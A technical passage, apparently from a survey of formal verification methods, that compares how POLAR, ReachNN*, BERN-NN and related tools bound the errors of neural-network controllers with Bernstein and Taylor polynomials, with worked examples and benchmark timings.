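Finding the error for a ReLU neuron takes no sampling. If the range [a, b] of the neuron's weighted sum doesn't cross zero, ReLU is linear there and the polynomial is exact. Otherwise a < 0 < b. Because ReLU is convex, its Bernstein polynomial p is also convex and lies on or above it. The slope of p on [a, b] stays between 0 and 1. The gap between p and ReLU therefore grows from a to 0, where ReLU has slope 0, and shrinks from 0 to b, where ReLU has slope 1. The largest error is at 0 and equals exactly p(0).

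POLAR moves the polynomial p down by p(0)/2 and uses the error interval from −p(0)/2 to p(0)/2. On [−1, 1], the degree-1 polynomial is (x + 1)/2, so p(0) = 0.5 and the Taylor model is x/2 + 0.25 with an error of ±0.25. The error falls to ±0.125 at degree 2 and to about ±0.094 at degree 4.

For the cooling controller max(0, x₁ − x₂) with both temperatures between 0 and 0.2, the weighted sum x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. At degree 1, POLAR gives 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.05 with an error of ±0.05. It computes this error bound by evaluating one polynomial at one point. ReachNN's degree-1 polynomial also has a true error of 0.05, but its sampled bound was still 0.054 after 10,000 samples.

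This shortcut came after the first version of POLAR. Huang and colleagues first used it in their 2022 entry to ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools. Wang and colleagues found that, on the ReLU controller of benchmark 5, it cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds with the same settings and tightened the flowpipes.

### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Approximating each neuron separately causes errors to accumulate inside the network. ReachNN compares its polynomial with the network's final output, so it doesn't need to track the errors of individual neurons. POLAR starts with an error interval for every neuron in the first hidden layer. For the next layer, it multiplies these intervals by the absolute values of the weights, adds them up, and adds the errors of that layer's own neurons.

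The toy controller max(0, −x) − max(0, x), which equals −x, shows how much this can loosen the error bound. On [−1, 1], the degree-1 Taylor models of the two neurons are −x/2 + 0.25 and x/2 + 0.25, each with an error of ±0.25. Subtracting them gives exactly −x, but the error intervals add up to ±0.5. The true error of each neuron is |x|/2 − 0.25, so the two errors always cancel, which adding the intervals ignores. Raising the degree to 4 still leaves ±0.19. ReachNN fits −x to the whole network with no error, and 400 samples are enough to certify a bound of 0.01, even though it overestimates L as 2. For a controller with one input, fitting the whole network can therefore take little computation and give a much tighter bound.

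POLAR recovers some of the lost cancellation by delaying the interval arithmetic. Suppose two neurons have independent errors e₁ and e₂, each within ±0.1. The next layer computes their sum and difference, and the layer after that adds the two results. The total error is (e₁ + e₂) + (e₁ − e₂) = 2e₁, which is within ±0.2. Interval arithmetic at each layer gives ±0.2 for both the sum and the difference, and so ±0.4 for the total. POLAR instead keeps the original intervals together with the accumulated weight matrices, which Huang and colleagues call a symbolic remainder, and computes an interval only at the end. The symbolic remainder covers the linear part of each neuron's polynomial, and the running time grows with the square of the number of layers instead of linearly. On a quadrotor benchmark, it made the error interval for the altitude after 50 control steps eight times narrower. It can't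 help the toy controller, because the two errors there arise in the same layer and POLAR treats them as independent.

### How often POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials

For sigmoid and tanh neurons, POLAR can also use a Taylor expansion. In an early version submitted to ICLR 2022, Huang and colleagues used Bernstein polynomials for every neuron, arguing that they are always more accurate than Taylor expansions of the same degree. This is false for tanh on [−0.5, 0.5], where the cubic Taylor expansion is more accurate than the cubic Bernstein polynomial.

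The submission supported the claim with a small sigmoid network. Taylor expansions of degree 2 gave error intervals of order 10²³ in the first hidden layer, while Bernstein polynomials gave ±0.132 at the output. The third derivative of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/8 in absolute value, and the weights in the example are no larger than 3, so a careful estimate of the Taylor error in that layer stays below 20. That is still useless for a function with values between 0 and 1, but the 10²³ must come mostly from the way the error was calculated.

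The published version tries both polynomials for each smooth neuron and keeps the one that gives the narrower interval after substitution, because the polynomial that fits better on its own can spread the incoming error more. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two cubic fits to the sigmoid, reporting an interval of about ±0.047 for the better fit and ±0.025 for the worse one. The ±0.047 figure is too large. The better fit has a slope of 0.25, so the incoming error of ±0.1 contributes ±0.025, and the other terms add less than 0.001. The worse fit still gives the narrower interval, but only by about 2%.

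On the quadrotor, with symbolic remainders switched on, POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for at most 4.8% of the 9,600 neuron evaluations in a run, and in several runs for none. Huang and colleagues explain that Taylor and Bernstein polynomials fit about equally well on narrow ranges, where the Taylor error formula gives a tighter bound than the sampling used for Bernstein polynomials. The few Bernstein fits still mattered for the widest initial set, which POLAR could handle only at degree 4 with both Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders switched on. For ReLU neurons, however, POLAR has to use a Bernstein polynomial whenever the input range contains zero.

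### POLAR against ReachNN\*

Huang and colleagues ran POLAR on a single processor core and ReachNN\* with a graphics processor. They used the six plants from 2019 with four controllers each, plus four larger problems. The table gives the range of running times in seconds across each plant's controllers.

| Plant | State variables | POLAR | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2 | 13–25 | 29–73, one Unknown |
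| Benchmark 2 | 2 | 1–10 | 5–75, one Unknown |
| Benchmark 3 | 2 | 13–38 | 89–146 |
| Benchmark 4 | 3 | 1–4 | 9–22 |
| Benchmark 5 | 3 | 5–31 | 41–117, two Unknown |
| Benchmark 6 | 4 | 19–32 | 1,130–13,350 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 312 | Unknown |
| Quadrotor following a planner | 6 | 61 | not applicable |
| Attitude control | 6 | 194 | not applicable |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1,271 | not applicable |

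POLAR settled all 28 cases and ReachNN\* settled 20. On those 20, POLAR was between 1.2 and 25 times as fast as ReachNN\* with two or three inputs, and between 59 and 445 times as fast with four. On the cruise control problem, ReachNN\* computed flowpipes for only 3 of the 50 control steps. Three cases are marked "not applicable" because the ReachNN\* software accepts only controllers with one output, although the method itself does not have this limit.

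These ratios depend heavily on the settings. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tuned each tool's settings for each benchmark and ran the same algorithm on the sigmoid controller of benchmark 6. It took about 0.75 seconds instead of 30, on the same kind of processor with one thread. Retuning might also have made ReachNN\* faster, though settings alone can't easily explain the 445-fold gap on that controller. Results also changed on benchmark 2, where ReachNN\* now handled the tanh controller and failed on the mixed one, the reverse of 2019.

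The 2021 table records a time for every "verified" case, but the appendix also counts a disproof as a success. This probably explains why the table seemed to reverse ReachNN's No for the sigmoid controller of benchmark 5. In 2023 Wang and colleagues listed the verdicts separately, and both POLAR and Verisig 2.0 again returned No for this controller. They also report No for the mixed controller of benchmark 3 and for the sigmoid and tanh controllers of benchmark 4. ReachNN had returned Yes for the two benchmark 4 controllers in 2019, and the verdicts probably differ because the goal box changed. RINO's verdicts matched the new ones, although its earlier ranges for the same two controllers lay inside the 2019 goal boxes.

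### Plants with up to twelve states

The largest problem in these tests is a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The controller has to bring the altitude into a target range within 50 control steps. Six of the variables, the position and velocity coordinates, start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six start at zero. With L = 10 and a target of 0.01, ReachNN's rule would need about 4.5 × 10²⁰ samples for the first control step alone, which would take more than 14,000 years at a billion samples per second.

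POLAR finished the 50 steps in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which also works layer by layer but only with smooth activation functions, took more than five hours for three steps, and its error intervals reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth step. A tool that works layer by layer must therefore also keep the errors small.

POLAR-Express, the 2023 version, runs the neurons of a layer in parallel and took 529 seconds on the quadrotor. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues write that methods that approximate a network as a whole "cannot handle systems with more than a few dimensions" because they have to sample the input space. In the journal version, they mention only problems of efficiency and scalability.

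The softer wording is more accurate, since the number of samples depends on L, the box and the target as well as on the number of inputs. With L = 1, box sides of 0.02 and a target of 0.01, the rule requires only 5 cells per side for six inputs, or 15,625 samples. Even twelve inputs need about 14 billion samples, fewer than the table above gives for four inputs. But few controllers have slopes that low in every direction without special training, and the box has to stay that small at every control step.

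Wang and colleagues compare POLAR-Express with six other tools on benchmarks that include all six plants from the 2019 paper, but they leave out ReachNN\*. The six are Verisig 2.0, RINO, CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and a combination of Flow\* with α,β-CROWN, a leading tool for bounding networks. POLAR-Express settled every case. The combination with α,β-CROWN settled only two, because it passes Flow\* only an interval for the control input. CORA came much closer to settling every case, and it was faster than POLAR-Express on the attitude control problem. It represents sets of states by polynomials, though without tracing every state back to its starting point.

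A sound method can also have unsound software. On the quadrotor, CORA's computed sets failed to contain simulated trajectories. CORA's developers confirmed an internal bug, and Wang and colleagues reran the tests after the fix. Comparing computed sets with simulations can quickly expose such errors, but passing this check doesn't prove that the sets are sound.

POLAR is limited mostly by the polynomials that describe the states. A polynomial of degree 4 in twelve variables can have 1,820 terms, and wider initial sets need more terms. On the quadrotor, POLAR took about 270 seconds at degree 4 when the six variables started within ±0.05 and 1,271 seconds when they started within ±0.4. Wang and colleagues name the number of state variables, the length of the control step and the number of steps as the main obstacles to larger systems.

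### Bounding a network without a plant

Bernstein polynomials can also bound a network's output when there is no control loop. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) encloses each ReLU neuron between two polynomials. The upper is the Bernstein polynomial p, and the lower is p − p(0), the same exact bound that POLAR uses. At degree 1 the upper polynomial is a straight line, the standard relaxation in many network verifiers, and higher degrees extend it.

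The tool keeps its polynomials in Bernstein form, where the smallest and largest coefficients bound the polynomial's values. For x² − x + 0.5 on [0, 1], the coefficients are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the range is at most [0, 0.5], compared with the [−0.5, 1.5] that ReachNN\* gets from its list of powers. These bounds are guaranteed only if the coefficients reproduce the polynomial exactly. The paper instead defines the coefficients as the polynomial's values on the grid, which can all be above its minimum. For (x − 0.25)² at degree 2, the smallest grid value is 0.0625, but the polynomial reaches 0.

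Fatnassi and colleagues report output bounds about half as wide as those of α-CROWN on real controllers, and running times under two minutes for networks with more than 1,000 neurons. But each polynomial is a function of all the network's inputs. If each layer doubles the degree, three hidden layers produce degree 8, and a polynomial of degree 8 in each of six inputs has 531,441 coefficients. Fitting Bernstein polynomials to single neurons avoids exponential sampling, but composing them can still produce exponentially large polynomials unless the tool cuts off the higher powers, as Flow\* and POLAR do.

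### Controllers that read images

A controller that steers from camera images can have thousands of inputs, and its behaviour also depends on how the camera turns a state into an image. No known formula describes this step, so neither ReachNN's sampling nor POLAR's layer-by-layer propagation can handle it. Like ReachNN, *Bridging Dimensions* replaces the whole controller, but it uses one or more small networks instead of a polynomial. These networks read physical states such as position and speed. The method trains them to imitate the image controller with a low Lipschitz constant and computes their flowpipes with POLAR.

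It then estimates the difference between the two controllers statistically. From each of k random starting states, it runs both systems and records the largest distance between their trajectories. For a failure probability α, the bound is the nth smallest of these k distances, where n is (k + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With k = 99 and α = 0.05, n is 95. A finite bound at this α requires k to be at least 19. The method widens the small controller's flowpipes by the bound. A variant compares the control inputs of the two systems instead of their trajectories.

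The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, and the method needs no Lipschitz constant for the image controller. But the guarantee holds only for a randomly chosen starting state, with a probability of at least 95% in this example. A sound error bound would cover every starting state, as the paper's own problem statement requires. All 99 runs could miss a small region where the two controllers differ greatly. The method also assumes that each state always produces the same image, and changes in weather or lighting would violate that assumption.

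### Polynomials in time

The trajectory polynomials of Sopasakis and of Cichella and colleagues also avoid the exponential growth, because time is their only variable. A plant with more state variables needs more polynomials, but not larger ones.
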